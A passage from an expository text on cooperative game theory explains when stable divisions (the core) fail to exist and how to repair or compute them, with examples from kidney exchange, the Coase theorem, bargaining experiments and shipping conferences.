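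subsidy = fractional value − partition value = n × ε = (1/γ − 1) × partition value.

The table gives all three measures for earlier examples.

| Game | Agents | Can earn | Need | Subsidy | ε per head | Proportion γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Carla | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Pairs that earn 6, 8 and 5 | 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.842 |
| Five cooks in teams of four | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
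| Nine residents, best town of eight | 9 | 567 | 576 | 9 | 1 | 0.984 |
| Teams of four | 1,003 | 2,500 | 2,507.5 | 7.5 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| Specialists and workers | 230 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Two thirds earn everything | 300 | 300 | 450 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The measures can rank games differently. The nine residents need the largest amount per head, but they earn 63 each, so proportionally they are within 2% of stability.

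Zou and colleagues also apply the subsidy calculation to games with a non-empty core, where it gives the largest tax an authority could collect before some group left. In Shapley and Shubik's game where three people together earn 3 and each pair could earn 1, paying each person 0.5 is enough to keep any pair from leaving, so the tax could be as high as 1.5.

### Agents who split their effort

The fractional value is what agents could earn if they divided their time among groups. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* models agents who can do this. Each agent has one unit of a resource, such as time or money, and may split it among several groups. The value function gives the earnings from every combination of partial contributions. Each group divides its earnings only among its contributors.

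In the earlier example, three agents each have 2 units of effort, and a task takes 3 units and pays 1. Letting agents split their effort makes a stable division possible. The second agent puts one unit into a task with the first and one unit into a task with the third, so the three earn 2 instead of 1. If the first and third agents each keep 2/3 of their task's payment and the second takes 1/3 from each task, everyone receives 2/3. No two agents can gain by leaving, because their combined 4 units are enough for only one task, which pays 1, and together they already receive 4/3.

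Letting agents split their effort between groups does not always make the core non-empty. If each agent has 1 unit of effort and a task takes 2, the three agents can complete only one task however they divide their effort, so the core remains empty. The core becomes non-empty if a group that works half the time earns half as much, because all three pairs can then work half-time and each person receives half a unit of payoff. The assumption of proportional earnings suits money or computing time better than work that two people must do at the same moment. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* extends the Bondareva–Shapley test to overlapping groups and proves that a generalized convexity condition guarantees a non-empty core under mild assumptions.

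When groups overlap, it is also less clear what leaving means, because an agent may withdraw from one group and stay in another. Stability then depends on how the partners in the other group react. In the *conservative* core, agents who change any of their contributions expect no further payoff from any group that includes agents who did not join in the change. In the *refined* core, they lose their share only in the groups where they changed their contribution.

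An example from the paper has two agents, with 4 and 6 units of effort. A task that takes 5 units pays 15, and one that takes 4 units pays 10. Together the agents can complete two of the larger tasks and earn 30. In the first plan below, agent 2 can withdraw 4 units from task 1, earn 10 alone and keep the 7 from task 2, for a total of 17. This division is in the conservative core, but that option keeps it out of the refined core. The second plan's division is in both cores, because an agent who withdraws from one task frees at most 3 units, which is too few for any task.

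| Plan | Agent | Effort in task 1 | Effort in task 2 | Paid from task 1 | Paid from task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Both agents receive 15 in either plan, so when groups overlap, whether a division is stable depends on who contributes to which task and who pays whom, as well as on the totals.

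### A continuum of agents

A second way to remove the gap is to leave each person whole but make the population infinitely divisible. A *continuum* is an idealised population with so many people that each has no weight in the total, like the points of a line. Its size is a mass instead of a whole number. For teams of four, we can cut a line of identical people into four equal pieces and team each person in the first piece with the people at the same position in the other three, so that nobody is left over.

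Mamoru Kaneko and Wooders defined the *f-core* for such populations, in which only finite groups can form or block. With finitely many types and a limit on group size, the f-core is non-empty, because any fractional plan can now be carried out as an actual partition. Suppose there is an equal mass of each of the types A, B and C, whose pairs AB, AC and BC earn 6, 8 and 5. Half of the As can work full-time with Bs, the other half with Cs, and the remaining Bs and Cs with each other. The payments that were stable for two copies of each person are stable here too. Five cooks and three helpers needed eight copies for a stable division, but a continuum has one for any ratio of cooks to helpers, even an irrational one.

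Both assumptions about groups matter. In the game where two thirds of the people can earn everything, the core is empty even with a continuum of people if a group with two thirds of the total mass may block. Kovalenkov and Wooders also point out that a model with a continuum is only an approximation to a finite economy. It describes the limit that 1,003 people come close to, but they are still 7.50 short.

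According to Wang's *Cooperation in Small Groups* (2020), when there may be infinitely many types, Kaneko and Wooders had proved existence only for a weaker notion of stability, in which payoffs need only be approximately feasible. Wang proves that an exactly stable partition exists for games with transferable utility. He assumes that group sizes have an upper limit, that the set of types is compact (roughly, it is bounded and includes its boundary), and that a group's earnings change continuously with its members' types. He does not assume superadditivity, so a larger group may earn less than its parts would separately.

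His proof uses *optimal transport*, the theory of how best to move a given distribution of mass from one place to another. For pairs, we can write any partition as a table in which each entry gives the mass of people of the row's type whose partners have the column's type. For the As, Bs and Cs above, the table is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

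Each row and column of the table sums to the mass of its type, so the table is a transport plan from the population to a copy of itself. It is also symmetric, as the roommate game requires. A continuum of agents can be divided into pairs this way, though three individual people cannot.

For groups of different sizes, Wang repeats the members in each group's list until all the lists have the same length. If groups have at most three members, six places are enough. The pair A–B becomes A, A, A, B, B, B, and the trio A–B–C becomes A, A, B, B, C, C. Wang values each list by its group's earnings per member. Finding the best partition is then a transport problem with six copies of the population instead of two.

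Hans Kellerer's 1984 duality theorem for such problems shows that the highest possible total earnings equal the lowest total payment at which no group blocks. Wang also shows that some partition achieves the highest earnings and some set of payments achieves the lowest total. Since the totals are equal, each group that forms receives exactly what it earns, so the division is stable. Payments vary continuously with type, so people with similar types receive similar amounts.

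With finitely many types, the stable payments are also unique for almost every mix of types. In the example of cooks and helpers, the stable payments can vary within a range only when there are exactly two helpers per cook.

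## How hard it is to find out whether the core is empty

The test for a non-empty core compares the partition value with the fractional value. Both are easy to work out for a handful of agents. But with n agents, the linear programme for the fractional value has a condition for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and the number of partitions grows even faster.

Finding the value of a single group can also be hard. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, study agents who pool their budgets to pay for all-or-nothing projects, such as a bridge funded by several towns. A group's value is the profit from the best set of projects it can afford, and finding that set can be NP-hard. A method is *fast* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and a problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every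 problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as timetabling. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

A list of all 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values lets us test whether the core is empty quickly relative to the length of the list, but the list is too long to write out when there are many agents. The practical question is how hard the test is for games that have a short description.

### Short lists of productive groups

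In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a game by listing only the groups that earn more than their members could earn in smaller groups. As with the lists of permitted groups, any other group earns the most it can by splitting into listed groups, so payments that satisfy every listed group satisfy all groups. A single linear programme with one condition for each listed group therefore gives the fractional value.

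Finding the partition value is the hard part. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether the core is non-empty is NP-complete for these games, meaning it is NP-hard and a "yes" answer is quick to check. Their proof starts from the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether, given 3m people and a list of possible teams of three, m of the teams can cover everyone exactly once.

To turn this into a game, let each listed team earn 3 and add two agents, X and Y. X and Y earn 6m together, X earns 6m with all 3m people, and so does Y. If m teams can cover everyone, the people earn 3m while X and Y earn 6m, and giving each person 1 and X and Y 3m each is stable. If no m teams can do this, at most m − 1 teams can form without overlapping, so all the agents together earn at most 9m − 3. But the three groups that earn 6m must each receive at least that much, and together they contain every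 agent twice, so a stable division requires a total of at least 9m. The core is then empty for the same reason as in the game of Ann, Ben and Carla, with the 3m people in place of one person.

Conitzer and Sandholm also show that the problem becomes easy if the description includes the total that all the agents can earn together. A single linear programme then determines whether that total is enough to satisfy every listed group, and finds a stable division if there is one. So agents who already know their best arrangement can easily check whether it is stable.

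This relies on transferable utility. Suppose two people can earn 1 each by leaving together but cannot then pay each other. They leave only if both currently receive less than 1, so a stable division must give one of them at least 1. If many such pairs overlap, finding the smallest total that satisfies them all means finding the smallest set of people that includes a member of every pair, which is an NP-hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that when people can transfer money only if everyone stays together, deciding whether the core is non-empty remains NP-complete even if the total they can earn together is known.

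### Pairs, and countries that exchange kidneys

When people work in pairs, the fractional value and the partition value are both easy to compute. A linear programme gives the fractional value, and as in the roommate game, it needs only the conditions on pairs and single people. With 30 people, that means 435 conditions on pairs instead of more than a billion on groups. A standard matching algorithm gives the partition value.

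Finding out whether the core is empty becomes hard again if each agent controls several of the individuals to be paired. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange*. Many kidney patients have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Larger pools of patients and donors allow more swaps, so some countries have merged theirs, including Denmark with Norway and Sweden. In a *partitioned matching game*, the agents are countries, and a group's value is the largest number of swaps possible among its patients, or the largest total weight of those swaps if some are worth more.

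Countries cannot transfer fractions of a transplant to each other, so the model sets a target for each country in each round. These targets may come from a division in the core. The programme then chooses, from the best sets of swaps, one that comes close to the targets, and carries any difference forward as credit for the next round.

An allocation can give every pair of countries at least what the pair could earn on its own and still give a larger group less than it could earn. Suppose that countries A, B and C have two patients each. One of A's patients can swap with one of B's, B's other patient with one of C's, and C's other patient with A's other patient. Any two of these countries can carry out one swap, and the three together can carry out three. A fourth country, D, has no possible swaps. If each swap is worth 1, and A, B and C receive 0.6 each while D receives 1.2, every pair of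 countries receives at least as much as it could earn. But A, B and C together receive 1.8 and could earn 3.

If no country has more than two patients, there is still a fast test for whether the core is empty, because each country swaps with at most two others and the swaps link countries into chains and rings. With three patients per country, the links can branch, and Benedek and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard, even if all swaps count equally. One matching computation still finds the total, so the difficulty is in computing the fractional value. Even checking whether a proposed division is in the core is hard, whereas in Conitzer and Sandholm's games it takes one comparison per listed group.

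The proof needs many countries with few patients each, while real international programmes have a few countries with many patients each. Ten countries can form only 1,023 groups, so a computer can find every group's value by matching and then solve the linear programme. The hard case is closer to a national programme in which many hospitals enter a few patients each.

Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus (2025), in *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs*, study a version in which countries cannot trade transplants. They prove that, for any fixed number of countries, there is a fast way to find out whether the core is empty. They also cite Collette's simulations, in which realistic programmes always had an outcome that no group of countries could improve for all its members, although specially constructed examples have none.

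### Pairs that interfere with one another

A two-sided market always has a stable division if each pair's earnings depend only on that pair. Du and colleagues show that the core can be empty when earnings also depend on which other pairs form. In one example, agents 1 and 2 are on one side and agents 3 and 4 on the other. Any pair with a member from each side earns 1, but two pairs working at the same time earn only 1 in total. The four agents have 1 to share, while the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 can each demand 1, so the core is empty.

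In this model, interference can only lower earnings, so the core conditions on pairs still imply all the others. The fractional value, which is what the best fractional plan would earn without interference, is easy to compute. But deciding whether some real plan earns that much, and so whether the core is non-empty, is NP-hard. This holds even in a two-sided market where each pair alone earns 1, because the plan must use a largest possible set of pairs and no two of them may interfere. If the core is known to be non-empty, one linear programme finds a stable division.

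In the model, agents interfere only with others in their own group, so a pair that leaves expects to work undisturbed by those who stay. If the agents who stay could still interfere with the pair, leaving would be worth less and the core could be larger.

### Searching and sampling

When there are too many groups to list, one approach is to add their conditions only as needed. The method starts with the conditions for a few groups, finds payments that satisfy them, and searches for the group that these payments leave furthest short. It then adds that group's condition and repeats until no group falls short. Each search is an optimisation problem, but the method may need the conditions for only a small fraction of the groups.

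Lee and colleagues use a method of this kind to find the best stable way to split agents who pool their budgets. With 30 agents, the method came within 1% of the best possible total after computing 766 of about a billion group values. With up to 16 agents, it found solutions and proved them optimal. Their definition of stability is weaker than the core because only members of the same group may leave together, so a solution may be unstable if agents from different groups can also leave together.

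Another approach is to sample groups at random, usually to find the *least core*, which is the strong epsilon-core for the smallest ε at which it is non-empty. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that solves the linear programme for the sampled groups only. If no division satisfies all the sampled groups with ε = 0, the core is empty. If one does, the core may still be empty, because the method's probabilistic guarantee allows a small fraction of all groups to get less than they could earn on their own.

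That fraction can matter. Suppose that 30 agents earn 30 together, that any smaller group containing agents 1 and 2 earns 1, and that all other groups earn 0. If agents 1 and 2 receive nothing and the others receive 30/28 each, the only group that can do better by leaving is the pair of agents 1 and 2. There are more than a billion possible groups, so a random sample would almost certainly miss that pair.

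Gemp and colleagues avoid linear programmes. One of their methods checks the groups one at a time. If a group's total payment falls short of what the group could earn on its own by more than ε, the method raises its members' payments equally to close the gap, then adjusts everyone's payments to restore the overall total. For Ann, Ben and Carla, starting from 1/3 each with ε = 0, the first step gives Ann and Ben 7/18 each and leaves Carla with 2/9. The payments never settle, because no division satisfies all three pairs. With ε = 1/3, the equal split needs no adjustment.

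The convergence proof for this method assumes that a division exists for the chosen ε. A faster version adjusts payments for a random batch of groups at each step, but halving its error bound takes about 16 times as many steps. A third method searches for the smallest ε and the payments at the same time.

These methods are also used in machine learning, where the "agents" are a model's inputs and the division shows how much each contributes to a prediction. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the choice of sampled groups can change the division.

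Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, keep the conditions for all groups and solve the linear programme many times, each time maximizing a different weighted sum of the payments. Every solution is a corner of the core, so every division they find is stable. If the core is empty, the first programme has no solution. Together, the corners they find approximate the core's shape. But the method needs the values of all 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and the largest test had 13 agents, who can form 8,191 groups.

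### Choosing a division whether or not the core is empty

Agents may need to divide their earnings even if no division is stable. The *nucleon*, which Ulrich Faigle, Walter Kern and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, is based on the fraction of its own value that each group receives, leaving out groups that can earn nothing and the group of all agents. Among divisions without negative payments, it makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The better-known *nucleolus* instead makes the largest shortfall in money as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. If one group could earn 100 and receives 90, and another could earn 1 and receives 0.5, the nucleolus gives priority to the first group and the nucleon to the second.

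Every game without negative group values has a nucleon, and if the core is non-empty, the nucleon is in the core. For Ann, Ben and Carla, the nucleon is the equal split. For the three people whose pairs earn 6, 8 and 5, it gives A about 3.79, B about 1.26 and C about 2.95. In both games, the nucleon consists of the scaled-down payments that give the best proportion γ.

When the core is non-empty, the nucleon narrows it down. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (Aziz and Csáji, 2026) gives an example with four agents in a line, where the three neighbouring pairs earn 5, 4 and 2. The best plan pairs agent 1 with agent 2 and agent 3 with agent 4, and earns 7.

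| Stage | Smallest fraction not yet fixed | Groups that receive it | What this fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 and 34 | 1 and 2 share 5, 3 and 4 share 2 |
| 2 | 6/5 | 123 and 124 | 3 and 4 receive 1 each |
| 3 | 4/3 | 23 and 134 | 1 receives 2/3, 2 receives 13/3 |

Faigle and colleagues had shown that a computer can find the nucleon quickly when agents work in pairs, by solving a series of linear programmes. Aziz and Csáji's algorithm, from October 2026, replaces the linear programmes with standard methods for matchings, shortest paths and network flows, and needs at most n − 1 stages for n agents.

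For countries with up to three patients each, they prove that finding the nucleon is NP-hard, because the nucleon can be used to tell whether a core is empty. They add two new agents who can earn 1 together and nothing with anyone else. In the nucleon of the enlarged game, the new agents together receive exactly 1 if the original core is non-empty, and less if it is empty. If Dan and Eve join Ann, Ben and Carla as the new agents, the five people earn 2 in total and each receives 0.4. Dan and Eve together receive 0.8, which is less than 1, so the other three have no stable division.

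## What an empty core says about behaviour

When the core is empty, every division of the money gives some group less than it could earn on its own. Economists disagree about what this implies for behaviour. The bargainers might regroup indefinitely, or they might stop for a reason the value function leaves out, such as the cost of another round of talks or a binding contract. Much of the argument has concerned an example with two factories and a laundry.

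### Two factories and a laundry

The *Coase theorem*, based on a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the arrangement that earns the most in total, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If a factory's smoke harms a laundry, the factory will close if that earns the two businesses more in total and stay open otherwise, whether or not the law makes it pay for the damage. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued in 1981 that the theorem can fail with more than two parties.

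Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, give an example in which smoke from factories A and B raises the costs of laundry C. Without any agreement, A earns 3,000, B earns 8,000 and C earns 24,000.

| Group | What its members agree to do | Earns together | Would earn separately | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | run the factories jointly | 15,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 |
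| A and C | close A | 31,000 | 27,000 | 4,000 |
| B and C | close B | 36,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| all three | close both factories | 40,000 | 35,000 | 5,000 |

If the factories do not have to pay for the damage, a stable division must give the three pairs at least 15,000, 31,000 and 36,000. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so the three firms together must receive at least half of the sum, 82,000, which is 41,000. They earn only 40,000, so the core is empty. The gains are those in Laplace Mermoud's three-person example, multiplied by 5,000.

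The bidding can cycle. If the three share their 40,000 as 5,000 for A, 10,000 for B and 25,000 for C, then A and C can leave and take 5,500 and 25,500. B, left with 8,000, can offer C 26,000 and keep 10,000. A, left with 3,000, can then offer B 10,500 and keep 4,500. C, left with 24,000, can offer A 5,500 again and keep 25,500.

If the factories must pay for the damage, a stable division exists. Factory A would earn 3,000 by running alone and cause 4,000 of damage, B would earn 8,000 and cause 9,000, and together they would earn 15,000 and cause 16,000. Both factories therefore close, the laundry keeps 40,000, and no group can do better. So the legal rights determine whether a stable division exists, although according to the theorem they should not affect which arrangement people choose.

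When two firms have an agreement and the third works alone, the three firms earn 39,000 in total, and all of them could gain by cooperating and sharing the extra 1,000. Every inefficient arrangement is therefore open to objection, just as the efficient ones are. The core does not favour any outcome, so the example does not prove that the firms will settle for less than 40,000.

### What regrouping costs

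Coase replied in the same year that studying a world without transaction costs, the costs of reaching an agreement, is useful only as a step towards analysing the real world, where these costs are positive. Guzzini and Palestrini take him to mean that such costs would make empty cores less of a problem. Lester Telser, an economist who applied the core to industries, still wrote in *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics* (1994) that the Coase theorem "needs much repair when there is an empty core", a passage Zhao quotes in a paper discussed below.

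Aivazian and Callen showed in 2003 that transaction costs can make an empty core more likely. The effect depends on how the cost of an agreement grows with the number of parties. The table adds illustrative costs to the example.

| Cost of an agreement | Each pair gains | All three gain | Total gain needed for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 2,000, however many firms sign | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
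| 500 for each firm that signs | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 times the square of the number of firms | 3,600 | 4,100 | 5,400 |

A fixed cost can make the core non-empty because it takes a larger share of a pair's gain than of the gain for all three. A cost per firm leaves the shortfall at 1,000. Aivazian and Callen assumed, as in the last row, that costs rise faster than membership, which widens the shortfall. Guzzini and Palestrini added the other cases and see no general reason to expect one pattern over another.

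A cost of breaking an agreement always helps to hold it together, because only the firms that leave pay it. If the three firms split their gain of 5,000 equally, each pair gets 3,333 but could get 4,000 by leaving. If leaving costs each firm 334, no pair has a reason to go. The equal split is in the epsilon-core described in an earlier section, with ε equal to a third of the 1,000 shortfall.

Guzzini and Palestrini argue that reputation imposes this kind of cost. Each time a firm breaks an agreement, it finds it harder to persuade new partners, so continued regrouping becomes more and more costly. They prove that if these costs are high enough, an agreement among all three firms is stable, but they leave open whether the firms will reach it.

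Telser (1996), in *Competition and the Core*, proposes a similar remedy for markets with an empty core. Firms that trade outside a central market must make a payment, and a large enough payment makes the core non-empty.

### Commitment

Under the definition of the core, any group can leave at any time, whatever its members have already promised. A penalty clause limits this by writing the cost of leaving into the contract. In papers from 1997 and 1999, Peter Bernholz went further and assumed binding contracts, which nobody can leave without the consent of everyone who signed.

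With binding contracts, the first agreement stops the cycle. If A and C have signed for 5,500 and 25,500, C cannot accept a better offer from B. All three firms can still agree to replace the contract, and they have a reason to, because together they would earn 1,000 more. They can therefore reach the efficient outcome, as Coase expected. But A and C keep the 4,000 they have already gained, and B can gain at most 1,000 by joining. If B and C had signed first, A would be the one who could gain at most 1,000. Each firm therefore wants to be in the first pair to sign, and the core does not identify which pair that will be.

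### Firms that work part-time

Zhao (2013), in *Two Mathematical Versions of the Coase Theorem*, questions whether 40,000 is the most the three owners can earn. He treats each group as a firm whose profit is proportional to the hours it operates. A and B work together from 8 a.m. to noon, A and C from noon to 4 p.m., and B and C from 4 to 8 p.m. Each owner works eight hours, and the three firms earn 7,500, 15,500 and 18,000. Their total, 41,000, is the fractional value, and the only stable division pays A 5,000, B 10,000 and C 26,000.

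In this solution, each firm operates for a share of the day equal to its *shadow value*, the amount by which the smallest total payment that satisfies every group would rise if the firm could earn one unit more. By duality, this equals the firm's balancing weight, which is one half for each pair. Zhao proves that if owners can divide their time like this and transaction costs are zero, they can always earn the fractional value and share it in a stable way.

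As with other half-time plans, the repair works only if half a day's work earns half a day's profit and the firms are open longer than each owner works. Here the firms are open for twelve hours and each owner works eight.

The figure of 31,000 for A and C is based on B's factory running, but in Zhao's timetable B is idle during their shift. If smoke does harm only while the laundry is open, the factories could run at night and there would be no damage to bargain over. The timetable is therefore a better solution to the game defined by the seven numbers than to the actual dispute.

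Zhao also uses the fractional value to set an upper limit on the cost of a merger. If the three owners could earn 43,000 together and the pairs' earnings stayed the same, forming the three-owner firm could cost up to 2,000 before some pair would do better on its own. In the original example, some pair would do better on its own even if the merger cost nothing.

### What people do in experiments

In *Threshold Task Games* (Gal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), 104 students in Singapore and Israel played 857 games for money. In each game, three to five players appeared as cats with ladders of different lengths. A group could combine its ladders to reach a ledge and share the fish there, so each ledge was a threshold task with ladder lengths as weights. Any player could propose a group, a ledge and a way of sharing the fish, and the group formed if everyone who was offered a share accepted. Its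 members then left the game with their fish, and the others could continue.

The players formed the best possible groups in 51.7% of games and earned on average 87% of the most they could have earned. They did much better when they had fewer options, finding the best groups in 92% of games with one task and 39.9% of games with four. Players with more weight held out for more. When offered 40% of the reward, the player with the lowest weight accepted about 70% of the time and the player with the highest weight about 20%.

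Gal and colleagues examined the stability of the divisions only in the 537 games with a non-empty core. In these games, 32.5% of outcomes were in the core, and more than half were less than 20% of the best total away from a stable division. So people often agree on something else even when a stable division exists. These results do not show how people divide the pay when no stable division exists.

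One of the games the paper describes has an empty core, although the paper does not discuss this. Three players had a weight of 15 and the fourth a weight of 20. Any three of them could complete a task worth 7, and all four together could earn no more. The fourth player kept refusing equal shares, so the others completed the task and took 2, 3 and 2. The fourth player could then have offered 3 each to the two who received 2 and kept 1, but the bargaining had ended because accepted proposals were final, as binding contracts would be.

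In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) tested the original objection in the laboratory, using games with empty and non-empty cores and different initial property rights. They found significantly more inefficient agreements and more bargaining rounds with cycles when the core was empty. The difference was largest when property rights were ill defined.

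In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) let three people make and accept offers in any order. Some sessions included a public chat. A group formed only if all its members agreed. All three were much more likely to agree when the core was non-empty, and the resulting divisions were often in the core.

Most of the other three-person agreements were in the *equal division core*, a larger set that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972 on the assumption that people consider leaving only for an equal split. Suppose all three people can earn 120 together, and the pairs AB, AC and BC can earn 100, 80 and 70. The core is empty because the pairs' earnings add up to 250, more than twice 120. But the division (50, 35, 35) is in the equal division core. A and B receive 85 together and could earn 100, but an equal split would give A only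 the 50 that A already has. Most of the divisions outside the equal division core gave B and C less than an equal split of their own earnings, an option they had overlooked.

### Foresight

A group blocks a division if its members can gain immediately, even if a counter-offer would soon wipe out the gain. The *bargaining set*, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s, allows for one counter-offer. Suppose any two of Ann, Ben and Carla can earn 12 together, and Ann and Ben have split it 6–6. Ann can offer Carla 5 and keep 7. But Ben can then offer Carla 6 and still keep 6, which leaves Ann with nothing. Ann's objection does not count, so the even split is in the bargaining set although it is not in the core. If Ann and Ben had split 7–5, Ben could offer Carla 6 and keep 6. Ann could not match that offer without giving up part of her 7, so Ben's objection would stand.

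In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), 72 people played almost exactly this game in groups of three, for 20 rounds. Each second, the players received 12 points if at least two of them had selected the same division on their screens. They could switch at any moment, and they lost nothing by delaying, because the game paused whenever there was no agreement. A round ended after 30 seconds of agreement. In the last ten rounds, they spent their time as follows.

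| Division | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| equal three-way split | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| even split between two | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| uneven split between two | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| uneven three-way split | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

When players could regroup freely and agreements were not binding, they kept regrouping, and most switches brought immediate gains to the players who made them. The even two-way splits, which form the bargaining set, lasted only slightly longer than the uneven ones. The equal three-way split lasted longest, even though any two players can block it by taking 6 each instead of 4.

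Some players may not have taken the 6 because they looked further ahead. If the three possible pairs take turns and always split evenly, each person is in a pair two thirds of the time and receives 4 per second on average, the same as in the three-way split. Leaving the three-way split then brings no lasting gain and makes payments less certain. Tremewan and Vanberg find evidence that risk aversion and fairness both made the three-way split common, and that loyalty can hold a pair together.

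### Agreements among shipping lines

Telser used the empty core to explain why firms in some industries make agreements about prices and output. The best-studied case is liner shipping, which carries cargo on regular schedules. From the 1870s, shipping lines on the same route formed *conferences*, which set prices and often shared out sailings or revenue.

*Competition and Cooperation in Liner Shipping* (Sjostrom, 2009) illustrates the argument with taxis that cost £5 per trip and hold two passengers, each of whom values the trip at £10. With three passengers the core is empty, for the same reason as with three parcels in vans that hold two. Ships resemble the taxis because a line pays most of the cost of a voyage whether or not the ship is full, and it cannot save unsold space for a later voyage.

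Stability also depends on capacity. If there are only three taxis, the core is empty with three or five passengers. With seven or more, passengers bid the fare up to £10, six of them travel, and the outcome is stable. The theory therefore predicts agreements mainly where demand is low compared with capacity or varies a lot.

The rival explanation is ordinary collusion, in which firms restrict output to raise prices. Sjostrom (1989), in *Collusion in Ocean Shipping*, tested both explanations with data on shipping conferences. Output was higher where a conference had a larger share of the market, and conferences were more dominant where demand was more variable. Both results fit the empty-core explanation and contradict the model of a cartel that restricts output. The 1989 study does not establish why a larger share raises output, but Sjostrom's later survey suggests cheaper contracting and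 more efficient production as reasons.

Craig Pirrong's 1992 study examined the theory's assumptions about costs, using data on routes between Europe and the Atlantic ports of the United States. The formula that fitted well was

ln C = β₀ + β₁Q,

where C is total cost and Q is output. With a positive β₁, the average cost C/Q first falls and then rises, and is lowest at Q = 1/β₁. The formula produces this shape for any positive β₁, so the more informative result is that average cost fell over a substantial range of output. This means that adding a ship can add a lot of capacity compared with demand, as adding a taxi does. Pirrong also argued that the theory explains why conferences were absent from tramp shipping, which has no fixed schedules. Only two attempts to form conferences there are known, and both failed.

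These cost estimates cannot rule out ordinary collusion, because firms with such costs can also form a cartel to raise prices. Sjostrom's test is more direct, but other studies he surveys have mixed results. One found that freight rates fell when a conference's market share fell, as the cartel model predicts, while another found no such effect. A 1984 US law let conference members depart from the agreed rates at ten days' notice, which should have weakened a cartel, but a study found no sign that it changed the conferences. In passenger shipping, by contrast, cartels appear to have reduced westward migration across the Atlantic by 20% to 25% in the first decade of the twentieth century. The two explanations can also both be true, since lines that cooperate to end instability can use the same agreement to raise prices.

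A 2002 laboratory study by Archibald, van Boening and Wilcox supports part of Telser's argument. When firms could avoid large costs by not producing, players formed cartels that were more efficient than competition. However, an industry with an empty core does not necessarily need to fix prices. As governments withdrew legal protection from conferences, shipping lines increasingly formed alliances, which share space on ships but do not set common prices. A line that can book part of a partner's ship does not have to add a whole sailing at a time, which eases the problem of indivisible ships.
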